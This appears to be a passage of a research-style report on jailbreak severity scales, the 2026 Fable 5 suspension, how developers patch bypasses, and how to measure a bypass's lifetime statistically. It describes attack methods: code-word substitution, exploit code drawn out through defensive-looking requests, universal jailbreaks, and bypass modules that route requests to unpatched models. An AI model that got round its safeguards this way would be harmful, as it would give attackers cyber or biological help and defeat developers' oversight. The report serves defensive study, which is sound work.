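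| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

These axes are very close to Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum and may have contributed to the new framework, but could not confirm that it did. Here too, capability gain limits the whole rating, and the baseline moves as other tools improve. For example, a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic may score 0, because attackers can already buy that service. It could score higher if the model ran a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum stresses that a 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and expects companies to handle such cases under their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

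The two scales differ more at the top of the capability axis. Anthropic gives its highest score for output that would help an expert, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak could remove nearly all of a mediocre model's protection and still offer nothing new, so it would match the descriptions of both a 3 and a 0. The Forum's emphasis on existing tools suggests the score should be 0, but raters could easily disagree.

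0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* shows that capability gain is not the only possible basis for a rating. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, uses this formula:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)$$

In 0DIN's formula, V is the share of vendors affected, M is the share of models affected, R is the share of test subjects the technique adapts to, and F is the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity, for a score of 6.95. The formula would give a high score to a jailbreak that produces textbook material on every model, but it also counts how many companies need to fix the problem, which neither of the newer frameworks measures.

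### What a module does to a rating

Packaging should make the most difference on the Forum's likelihood axes. Suppose an expert spends months finding a jailbreak that requires guiding the model by hand at every stage. With invented scores, it might get 2 for capability gain, 3 for scope, and 0 for both deployment and discovery. If somebody then builds the same jailbreak into a publicly listed module that a novice can install and run, deployment and discovery could both rise to 3. The total would rise from 5 to 11 out of 12 if raters simply add the scores.

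The increase would often be smaller. A module its makers keep private, like the Hephaestus toolkit in Talos's study, adds little to ease of discovery. A 3 for deployment requires a novice to complete an attack, which takes more than getting past a refusal. A rater should test the module before giving it a high score, rather than rely on its seller's claims.

If capability gain is zero, packaging doesn't affect the rating. A module that thousands of people use to get help already available from a search engine would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. That rating may understate the module's importance as a warning, because its maintainer could add a more powerful technique in the next update.

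A module's rating can also depend on whether the rater scores it as a whole or in parts. A module with five jailbreaks, each good for one kind of attack, gives its user a broad bypass, but a rater who scored the five separately would find five narrow ones. Anthropic's provision for jailbreaks that are worse in combination would allow a higher rating, but only if the rater had seen the whole module. The axes in both frameworks also don't measure how quickly a bypass returns after a patch. Anthropic lets raters add severity when no early fix is available, but a jailbreak that a developer can fix in a day and the module's maintainer can restore the next day doesn't clearly qualify.

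How dangerous a module is also depends on where someone runs it. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's production systems. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access.

Security teams have had a similar problem with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws. Its base scores leave out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced deadlines based on these scores with a decision procedure that takes such facts into account. The article's author has a stake as a founding member of a rival scoring project for AI, but the criticism applies to that project too. A severity score helps people describe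 a jailbreak to each other, but it doesn't measure the risk to a particular company.

Critics have also questioned who should control the scale. In July, Techzine worried that Anthropic was writing rules for the whole industry and noted that OpenAI was missing from Anthropic's list of partners. The Forum's version addresses the second complaint, since OpenAI is a founding member, but not Resilient Cyber's broader objection that the companies whose models need rating shouldn't own the rating system.

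### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's scale came out of a dispute about severity that had already led to two of its models going offline. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all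 users"* identifies the measure as export controls from the Department of Commerce. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives the same dates for the end of the controls and Fable 5's return.

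The cause was the Amazon report, which described getting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

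Anthropic called the bypass minor for several reasons. It said the flaws were simple and previously known, and it had found that less capable models could identify them too. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic believed the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had revealed none of Mythos 5's special abilities. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It did accept that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

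Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her. Willison (2026) quotes her argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor, though it admitted knowing very little about the details.

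The US government evidently took the risk more seriously, but its reasoning is harder to assess because, by Anthropic's account, the letter didn't explain it. Resilient Cyber thinks the government feared that people could jailbreak a frontier model to get offensive cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that even narrow jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk areas. They cite the Fable 5 case, but the suspension is evidence of the government's alarm and only weak evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

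A better argument against Anthropic is that it may be right about the harm but a little too generous about the safeguards. In its own list of what Fable 5 should block, published after the models returned, Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The safety margin mostly overlaps with the low-risk category. So it looks like the safeguards should have stopped the code in the Amazon report for more than precautionary reasons, even if the code gave attackers nothing new.

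On Anthropic's scale, the bypass would probably be rated CJS-0, since other models matched everything in Amazon's report. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and its rule that scoring stops when there is no gain over other models settles the dispute in Anthropic's favour. The rule is still sensible, and the Forum has adopted something similar. It is harder to tell whether the gain was really zero, because Anthropic compared the models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A technique that finds easy flaws in one codebase might find difficult ones in another, especially when the underlying model is the same as Mythos 5. A more convincing test would use software with flaws that weaker models can't find.

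## How developers repair a known bypass

After accepting a report of a working bypass, a developer needs a change that stops that bypass and others like it without turning away too many honest users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's routine as reproducing a reported jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again.

### From a report to a tested fix

Suppose a researcher reports that a model will help write malware if the user swaps the alarming terms for code words. Engineers first have to reproduce the bypass. It may succeed only some of the time, or only on one version of the model, so they need to run it repeatedly under the researcher's conditions. They also have to find out which layer of safeguards failed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an arrangement that helps with this, in which OpenAI let AISI testers who were looking for ways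 past its biological safeguards switch off certain protections and probe the rest.

The engineers then write related cases with different code words, harmful requests and perhaps languages. They should keep some of these back to test later whether the patch covers the technique or only the examples.

Developers choose a repair based on where the failure was. Between May and August 2025, AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product's code, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers on a particular weakness. AISI also found settings that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Improving a classifier doesn't help if the text never reaches it, and OpenAI fixed these problems by changing the configuration.

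Before releasing a patch, the engineers run the changed system on ordinary requests and count how many it now blocks by mistake. Afterwards they test the bypass again. Replaying the reported prompt is the easiest test but the least informative, and the cases they held back are a better one. The best test is to have a skilled tester who knows about the patch try to get around it, because the maintainer of a bypass module would do the same.

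These tests can produce very different results. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take many tool calls. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded 83.0% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%. After further fixes, that attack's success rate was 0%.

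AISI tested the same safeguards in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every one, often within hours. OpenAI made repairs after each round, working to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones. AISI's testers had advantages that criminals lack, including being able to see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels while testing. The results are therefore better evidence that weaknesses remained than of how quickly an outsider would find them.

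### Speed, reach and cost

The quickest repairs are to ordinary software. In July 2025, while working with OpenAI on security, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with an attack that hijacks the agent, they let an intruder take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

Retraining a flagship model costs so much and takes so long that the refusal training of models in use is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A separate classifier is much easier to update.

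| Kind of patch | Speed | Reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix to a product's code or settings | One business day for ChatGPT Agent | Everyone who uses the product, but only against that flaw | Engineers' time |
| Restriction on an account | As soon as the developer trusts its evidence | Every technique the account uses, but no other account | Honest users who lose access |
| New or retrained classifier | Weekly in an experiment, about two and a half weeks for Fable 5 | Every user of the models it protects | Harmless requests blocked, and extra computing |
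| Retrained model | Often months | Only versions released afterwards | Another round of training and testing |

Retraining can also change behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data on the boundary between biology questions the model should refuse and those it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of benign biology prompts without refusing unnecessarily, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. On the most severe prompts, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. These figures exclude the classifiers, which might have blocked the additional unsafe responses.

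A classifier patch doesn't always work on the next model. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations as it writes. If they predict harmful text, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. A classifier that reads only text should be easier to reuse, though a new model may write in ways its training data didn't cover.

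### Learning from a few observed attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers can block a new kind of jailbreak using only the one or two examples they may have seen when it appears. Attackers had broken some earlier defences within hours of release, and nobody had built a system that resisted every attack. The paper therefore proposed that developers also watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears.

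One repair method relies on jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model reads one observed attack, summarises its strategy, and writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. In one study, researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy. They mixed the results with harmless queries and used them to adapt the defence, for instance by retraining a filter that reads each message before the main model does.

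They tried this with six attack strategies on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. One set of test attacks used the strategies the defence had observed, with new harmful requests, and the other used altered versions of those strategies. For example, if the observed attack hid a request in one code, the altered attack used a different code.

After retraining on one example of each strategy, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the observed strategies and by 93.6% on altered ones. A simpler defence, which blocked messages that matched text patterns, cut the rate by more than 93% on the observed strategies, but its effectiveness fell much more than the filter's on the altered ones. Two patches can therefore perform almost equally well against the original attack but very differently against a later version.

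Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. Averaged over both sets of attacks, the success rate against the retrained filter was 12% when it learned only from the observed examples and about 1.3% with the full set of generated ones. Using a more capable model to write the generated examples helped less consistently.

This is fairly strong evidence that a patch can stop a technique and not just one wording of it, but the test conditions favoured the defence. The researchers chose the altered strategies in advance, and nobody studied the retrained filter and attacked it again. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways to exploit it. The rate of false alarms was low, but it might be higher on other chats, because the harmless queries for training and testing came from the same collection and the filter could have learned to recognise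 that collection.

Rapid response also lets the first attacks through. It works only if the developer notices successful jailbreaks soon afterwards and those early successes do limited harm. If one answer could help someone kill thousands of people, a repair the next day is too late. Rapid response is better suited to attacks that need a long series of answers. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, which gives a developer some chance to step in before the attack is finished.

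AI companies have since built parts of this into their operations. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. OpenAI has a rapid response team for GPT-5.6 and runs automated attacks on the model while customers use it. The companies' announcements don't repeat Peng and colleagues' comparison between observed and altered attacks on a system in use.

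### What happens to a detector that nobody updates

Piet and colleagues studied how well a detector performs as jailbreaks change from month to month. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from prompts posted on forums and similar sites. For the other 3,000, they drew ten prompts a day from a set of 76 taken from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, favouring those that were popular or rising at the time. They paired nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful request.

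They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They also tried retraining it every week, using either labels from people or the detector's own labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each version caught over the whole period, at two false-alarm settings.

| Detector | Caught when 1% of harmless queries trigger it | Caught when 0.1% do |
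|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks the detector missed from about 4% to 0.3%. Human labels made no difference, so a developer might keep a detector current cheaply. On the last month's data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining.

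Even the retrained detector's lower false-alarm rate would annoy people at scale. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak (an invented figure). In a million requests, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 jailbreaks but also block about 1,000 harmless requests, or about ten for each jailbreak.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if the detector is already good and the attacks change gradually. When Piet and colleagues started the detector with one week of labelled data instead of a month, weekly retraining on its own labels left it slightly worse than no retraining, at 97.5% against 98.0%. It also did badly on unfamiliar attacks generated with two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG. Of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers, it caught only 10% from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG. A detector that misses an attack will also label it harmless and train on that label,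 which could make it more likely to miss the next one.

For sudden changes, they built a second system called active monitoring. When an answer looks harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carried, and the system attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests of different kinds. If the new answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system counts the text as a universal jailbreak. This caught 51% of the harmful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the harmful GCG attacks. Because the system runs after the model has answered, it is better for discovering attacks than for stopping them. A developer could use the jailbreaks it finds to retrain the faster detector.

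Retraining handles slow drift well but sudden change badly, so it would work better against a maintainer who changes a bypass module's wording a little each week than against one who switches to a different technique. The study probably understates both problems, because it assumes that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it, and much of its data repeats the same 76 prompts. It also covers only single messages that people wrote in 2023.

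### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers on data produced from a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block, which it calls a constitution. Engineers can repair a classifier by rewriting a rule, producing new examples from it and retraining, without waiting for attackers to supply examples of everything the rule should cover.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, needed 23.7% more computing, while their 2026 successor needs only about 1% more. This makes it practical for a developer to run a repaired classifier on every conversation, not just those from suspicious accounts. Piet and colleagues criticized the 2025 system for making no provision for jailbreaks that change over time. The constitution makes the classifiers easier to update, but someone still has to notice when they need it.

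Safeguards can also block harmless requests, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company reduced such errors. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it had no precise classifier ready and feared that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Users who asked about symptoms or laboratory results were sent to a less capable model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, the change cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

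Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and professional research with dangerous uses. But the company doesn't give block rates for the old and new classifiers, so readers can't tell whether the new one blocks fewer of these requests. A repair that lets more honest requests through should get the same adversarial testing as one that blocks a jailbreak.

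### Fable 5's replacement classifier

The bypass in Amazon's report led to the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the narrow behaviour described in the report and announced the classifier on 30 June 2026, 18 days after the government's directive.

Anthropic reports a block rate of over 99% for this technique but doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or how much their wording varied. If every attempt in a test fails, it takes about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1% (0.99^300 is about 0.05). The attempts also have to differ from one another, because 300 near-copies of Amazon's prompts would show little more than that the classifier had learned those prompts. CAISI's researchers also tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic reports only their overall judgement and doesn't attribute the 99% figure to them.

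Anthropic added the new classifier to a system that already had an unusually wide safety margin, which is the set of harmless requests that Anthropic knowingly blocks. A developer in effect sets this margin by choosing the score at which the classifier blocks a request. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk security tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find or testing encryption protocols for research.

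The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks nobody has reported yet, since minor ones don't get beyond it. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Anthropic says its new classifier, which repairs the bypass, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no number. Debugging is on the company's own list of benign uses that the classifiers should leave alone. The increase is more or less to be expected, because the bypass consisted of asking for something programmers ask for every day.

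When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but Opus 4.8 was one of the models that matched everything in Amazon's report. A user blocked by the new classifier may therefore get much the same help a moment later, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. The 99% figure measures what Fable 5 withholds and doesn't account for help the user then gets from Opus 4.8.

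### The fix for GPT-5.5 that nobody verified

AISI found a more serious bypass in GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that experts took six hours to develop this universal jailbreak. It drew forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked over several turns with the model acting as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but AISI couldn't establish whether the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

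The Decoder reported the same gap at the time, and no one seems to have published a retest of the GPT-5.5 fix since. AISI's later rounds tested GPT-5.6, a different model with additional safeguards, so they can't show whether that fix held.

OpenAI says its final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other outside testing campaigns. This is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but OpenAI lists the campaigns separately from AISI's work. The test also used attacks the company already knew about, and someone who had just built a universal jailbreak in six hours would probably do more than replay it.

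OpenAI changed the safeguards, but the people who had broken them couldn't confirm the result. A developer can write a good patch and still leave outsiders unable to judge it through a mundane failure, such as giving them the wrong settings or releasing the product before they can try again. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this.

### What a patch can't reach

A patch changes only the systems its developer controls, so downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay unpatched. Hosted models have a milder form of this problem because companies run several versions at once. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, its coding agent Codex and its ChatGPT Work product stayed on the July versions. Both sets of models had the safeguards OpenAI described in July. A patch to a shared text classifier could protect both, but better refusal training in the August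 versions does not protect people using the July ones. Because Codex is an agent, it is also closer than an ordinary chat to the setting in which a bypass module runs.

An older model can still be worth repairing after a newer one is released. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000, for GPT-5.5 as well as the newer GPT-5.6. The equal reward suggests that the older model still matters to the company.

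One company also can't repair another's model. Anthropic's new classifier has no effect on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, two models from other developers that could find the flaws in Amazon's report. If a jailbreak itself works on other companies' models, each company has to learn of it and write its own patch, and the technique stays useful somewhere until the slowest company has done so.

Some weaknesses are also hard to fix in the model where they were found, because the attack uses an ability that honest users need too, such as following long instructions.

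The maintainer of a bypass module can use any of these gaps. If the module works with several models, it can send a request to an older version or another company's model when a patch blocks the first choice. The patched model's developer may then truthfully report a block rate of nearly 100%, even though the module's users lose only the patched model's advantages over the alternatives.

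## How to measure the lifetime of a bypass

How long a bypass lasts depends on whether the bypass is defined as the jailbreak text or the module that uses it. If a patch blocks the text but the module still works using another method, the text might have a lifetime of weeks and the module one of years.

### What to follow, and from when

To measure the lifetime of a wording, a tester replays the same text at every check. For a technique, the tester writes new wordings for each check by a fixed procedure, so that later ones aren't better or worse than earlier ones. For a module, the tester runs the maintainer's current version in a contained environment, so the result includes the effect of the maintainer's repairs.

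In February 2026 MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a method for keeping jailbreak tests comparable. It sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model and puts each attack in exactly one category. Testers document their settings, write several variants for each category by stated rules, and also run a baseline without the attack. The baseline matters for measuring lifetimes because if a new version of a model answers 30% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, a bypass that succeeds 30% of the time adds nothing. The method covers only single messages, so a test of agents would also have to keep the framework's version and memory contents constant.

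The choice of starting date can change the measured lifetime as much as the choice of what to track. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak on 1 March, a researcher reports it on 1 April, the developer patches it on 1 May, and a second patch stops it on 1 June. The jailbreak lasted three months from discovery, two from the report and one from the first patch. The time from discovery shows how long attackers could use it, and the time from the first patch shows how long it kept working after the developer first tried to fix it.

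A study that begins with famous old jailbreaks will probably overestimate lifetimes, because the ones that stopped working within days never became famous. Testers can reduce this bias by adding jailbreaks to the study as people discover them.

Evaluators also have to define failure before they start. One reasonable rule is that a technique has failed when its success rate on a fixed set of requests stays below 20% at two checks in a row. Even with a good rule, time to first failure may mislead for a module, because the maintainer can restore it, so the share of time it works is probably the better measure. If a patch stops a module once a month and the maintainer restores it a week later, the module works about three quarters of the time, though its time to first failure is at most a month.

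### The survival estimate

Some techniques will still work when a study ends. Others will leave it early, for example because the developer retires the model. Statisticians call these cases censored, since the tester knows that the technique lasted at least a certain time but not how much longer. The standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

$$S(t) = \prod_{i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

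S(t) is the estimated share of techniques that still work after time t. In each period i, n_i is the number of techniques still working and still in the study (those "at risk"), and d_i is the number of those that fail.

In a hypothetical study of 20 techniques, 8 fail in the first month. Two of the remaining 12 then leave the study, and 4 of the other 10 fail in the second month.

| Month | At risk | Failed | Share surviving the month | S(t) |
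|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |

The median lifetime is the first time at which S(t) is 0.5 or less, which here is two months. The tester checks only once a month, so the true median could lie anywhere in the second month.

Simpler methods give worse answers. The twelve techniques that failed lasted an average of only 1.3 months, but that average leaves out the six that were still working, which are the most durable in the study. Dividing those six by the original 20 gives 0.30, but this counts the two that left the study as failures.

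The estimate assumes that the techniques that left the test would have failed at the same rate as those that stayed. That is plausible if the developer retired a model for commercial reasons, but wrong if the tester dropped two techniques because they had begun to look weak. In this example the possible error is limited, since S(2) would be 0.30 if both had failed in the second month and 0.40 if both had survived it.

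The small sample is a bigger problem. The usual standard error for this estimate is about 0.11, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.58. That interval includes 0.5, so the median could be longer than two months. Reports of a lifetime based on 20 techniques should include the interval.

### How a module can outlast its parts

The numbers here are also invented. Suppose each technique has a 50% chance of surviving any given month, and so a 12.5% chance of surviving three. A module contains ten of them, and they fail independently. The chance that at least one still works after three months is

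$$1 - (1 - 0.125)^{10} \approx 73.7\%$$

In this example, the median lifetime is one month for a single technique and about 3.9 months for the module. Nobody has improved any technique or maintained the module. It lasts longer only because its user needs just one of its ten techniques to work.

If all ten techniques depend on the same weakness and one patch removes them together, the chance that the module survives three months is 12.5%, the same as for one technique. If five depend on one weakness and five on another, the chance is 1 − 0.875², or 23.4%. A module's survival therefore depends far more on how many separate weaknesses it exploits than on how many jailbreaks it lists, and a module advertised as having fifty jailbreaks may exploit only two weaknesses.

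If the maintainer replaces every failed technique at the end of each month, the module stops working only when all ten fail in the same month. If failures are independent, the chance of that in any given month is about one in a thousand, so the module would last roughly as long as the maintainer kept updating it. Real techniques share weaknesses, so this estimate is much too favourable to the attacker, but it shows why a study of unmaintained prompts can't give the lifetime of a maintained module.

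A module may also survive but work for fewer kinds of misuse. For example, its last working technique might succeed on requests for phishing e-mails but no longer on requests for malware. Testers should therefore calculate survival separately for each domain of misuse.

Working on several models gives a module another kind of reserve. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, propose a set of measures called Security Cube, and one of them shows how widely an attack's success is spread:

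$$\text{concentration} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_N}\right)^2$$

Here α_i is the attack success rate on model i. With ten models, the result is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. For 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, the result ranged from 0.11 to 0.16. An attack that works equally well on six models and fails on the other four would score about 0.16, so none of the 13 depended on just one or two models.

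That result mostly concerns techniques, because the researchers ran each method against each model. When they replayed prompts made for one model on another, average success rates ranged from about 4% to 43%, depending on the attack. The two tests used different target models, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak that fails once may succeed on the next try. If each try has a 2% chance and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

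$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 63.6\%$$

Suppose a patch cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 2%. A tester who tries the jailbreak once will almost certainly conclude that it no longer works, while one who tries it 50 times will probably find that it still does. A reported lifetime therefore means little unless the study states how many attempts it allowed at each check. When Timm and colleagues measured how often models comply without any jailbreak, they sent each request ten times and counted the model as compliant if any answer passed, to imitate a person who keeps asking.

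Independence is a strong assumption, though. An average of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance, or that one request in fifty always succeeds and the others never do. In the second case, 50 tries at a randomly chosen request succeed only 2% of the time, because repetition doesn't help. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that success can grow slowly, as a polynomial in the number of samples, or exponentially once an attacker injects text into the prompt. So no single formula converts a one-try success rate into a fifty-try rate for every attack.

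*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measures "time-to-unsafe-sampling", the number of answers a model has to generate before one is unsafe. This number can be very hard to observe for a well-trained model. The paper's 2025 version gives the example of an unsafe answer with a one-in-a-million chance, which a tester who generates ten answers per prompt will almost never see. It also notes that when a user asks ChatGPT to regenerate an answer, the new one may depend on earlier ones. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), sampling each prompt repeatedly changed how several models ranked against each other.

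The opposite mistake is to conclude that a technique has stopped working when it still works. Xu and colleagues used each attack method to generate ten prompts for each of twelve harmful questions, and measured how much the results varied. The values they report match the standard deviation of ten results scored 1 or 0, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate of p. This is zero both when an attack always works and when it never does, so a "stable" attack may be one that always fails.

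The method with the highest average success rate across the ten models, 66.6%, was also the least stable, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That value corresponds to a success rate of about 26% or 74% on a question. If a technique works 74% of the time and a tester tries it once a month, it has about a 60% chance of failing at least one of the first three checks, even if nobody patches anything. Yet 20 of the 28 earlier studies and benchmarks that Xu and colleagues reviewed measured attacks by success rate alone.

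### Survival over tries and survival over months

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applied the Kaplan–Meier estimate to repeated attacks. The study sent 60 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, to three small open-weight models, repeating each prompt word for word until the model complied or ten tries were up. Partial compliance counted as a jailbreak if the answer contained steps a user could act on. The study treated prompts that had not succeeded after ten tries as censored.

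| Model | Prompts still resisted after 5 tries | After 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 93% |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly the weakest, but the difference between the other two could easily be due to chance. The judge's labels differed from human labels on 17.1% of 749 test cases and were inconclusive on another 6.4%, so the percentages are uncertain. Topol describes the work as preliminary.

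The paper's median times show what happens when censored cases are left out. The paper gives a median of two tries for Llama, although 90% of the prompts had still not succeeded after ten. That figure seems to be the median among only the six prompts that worked. The paper also gives a median of two for Phi-3 Mini, but its survival curve for that model doesn't fall below one half until between the sixth and tenth tries.

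Topol also calculated the hazard, the chance that a prompt succeeds on a given try after failing on all the earlier ones. For Phi-3 Mini the hazard fell over time, and Topol interprets the early peaks as a window in which the model's protection weakens. A simpler explanation is that some prompts are easier than others. Suppose half the prompts have a 30% chance of success on every try and the other half never succeed. The hazard then falls from 15% on the first try to about 4% on the sixth, even though the model hasn't changed, because the easy prompts succeed and drop out.

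Topol's curves use the same formula as the invented study of 20 techniques, but they measure how many tries a refusal lasts against a model that nobody changes. A study of bypass lifetimes measures how many months a bypass keeps working while the developer is able to patch it. A model could resist a prompt for ten tries today and still be open to it a year later, or fail on the first try today and be patched tomorrow. *Time-To-Inconsistency* measures time in conversation turns, using 36,951 turns with nine models.

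The two approaches can be combined. A tester could repeat Topol's procedure every month with the same limit on tries, and count a bypass as no longer working when the share of requests that succeed within that limit falls below a chosen threshold.

### Errors by the judge

A lifetime study may need thousands of verdicts, so most of them will come from an automated judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers and misses a share m of real successes. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate q is

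$$q = p(1 - m) + (1 - p)f \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - m}$$

The judge that Timm and colleagues used had an f of 2.3% and an m of 23.6%. With those values, a bypass that truly works on 80% of requests would score about 62%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, and a tester might wrongly report that a patch had weakened it. The second formula corrects for this, but only if the error rates apply to the attack being tested. The same judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity, which supports MLCommons' advice to check judges separately for each family of attacks.

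Repeated attempts make a false alarm much more likely. If a bypass no longer works and the judge wrongly flags 2.3% of answers as successes at random, the chance of at least one false success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.977^50, or about 69%. Real judges probably make fewer mistakes on flat refusals, so the true figure may be much lower. But if a patched bypass appears to succeed after many tries, a person should read the answer before anyone reports that the bypass works again.

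Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *JailMeter* how far judges can disagree. They applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini, and discarded answers with obvious refusal phrases. People then labelled 330 of the remaining answers. An answer counted as a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely, clearly and on topic.

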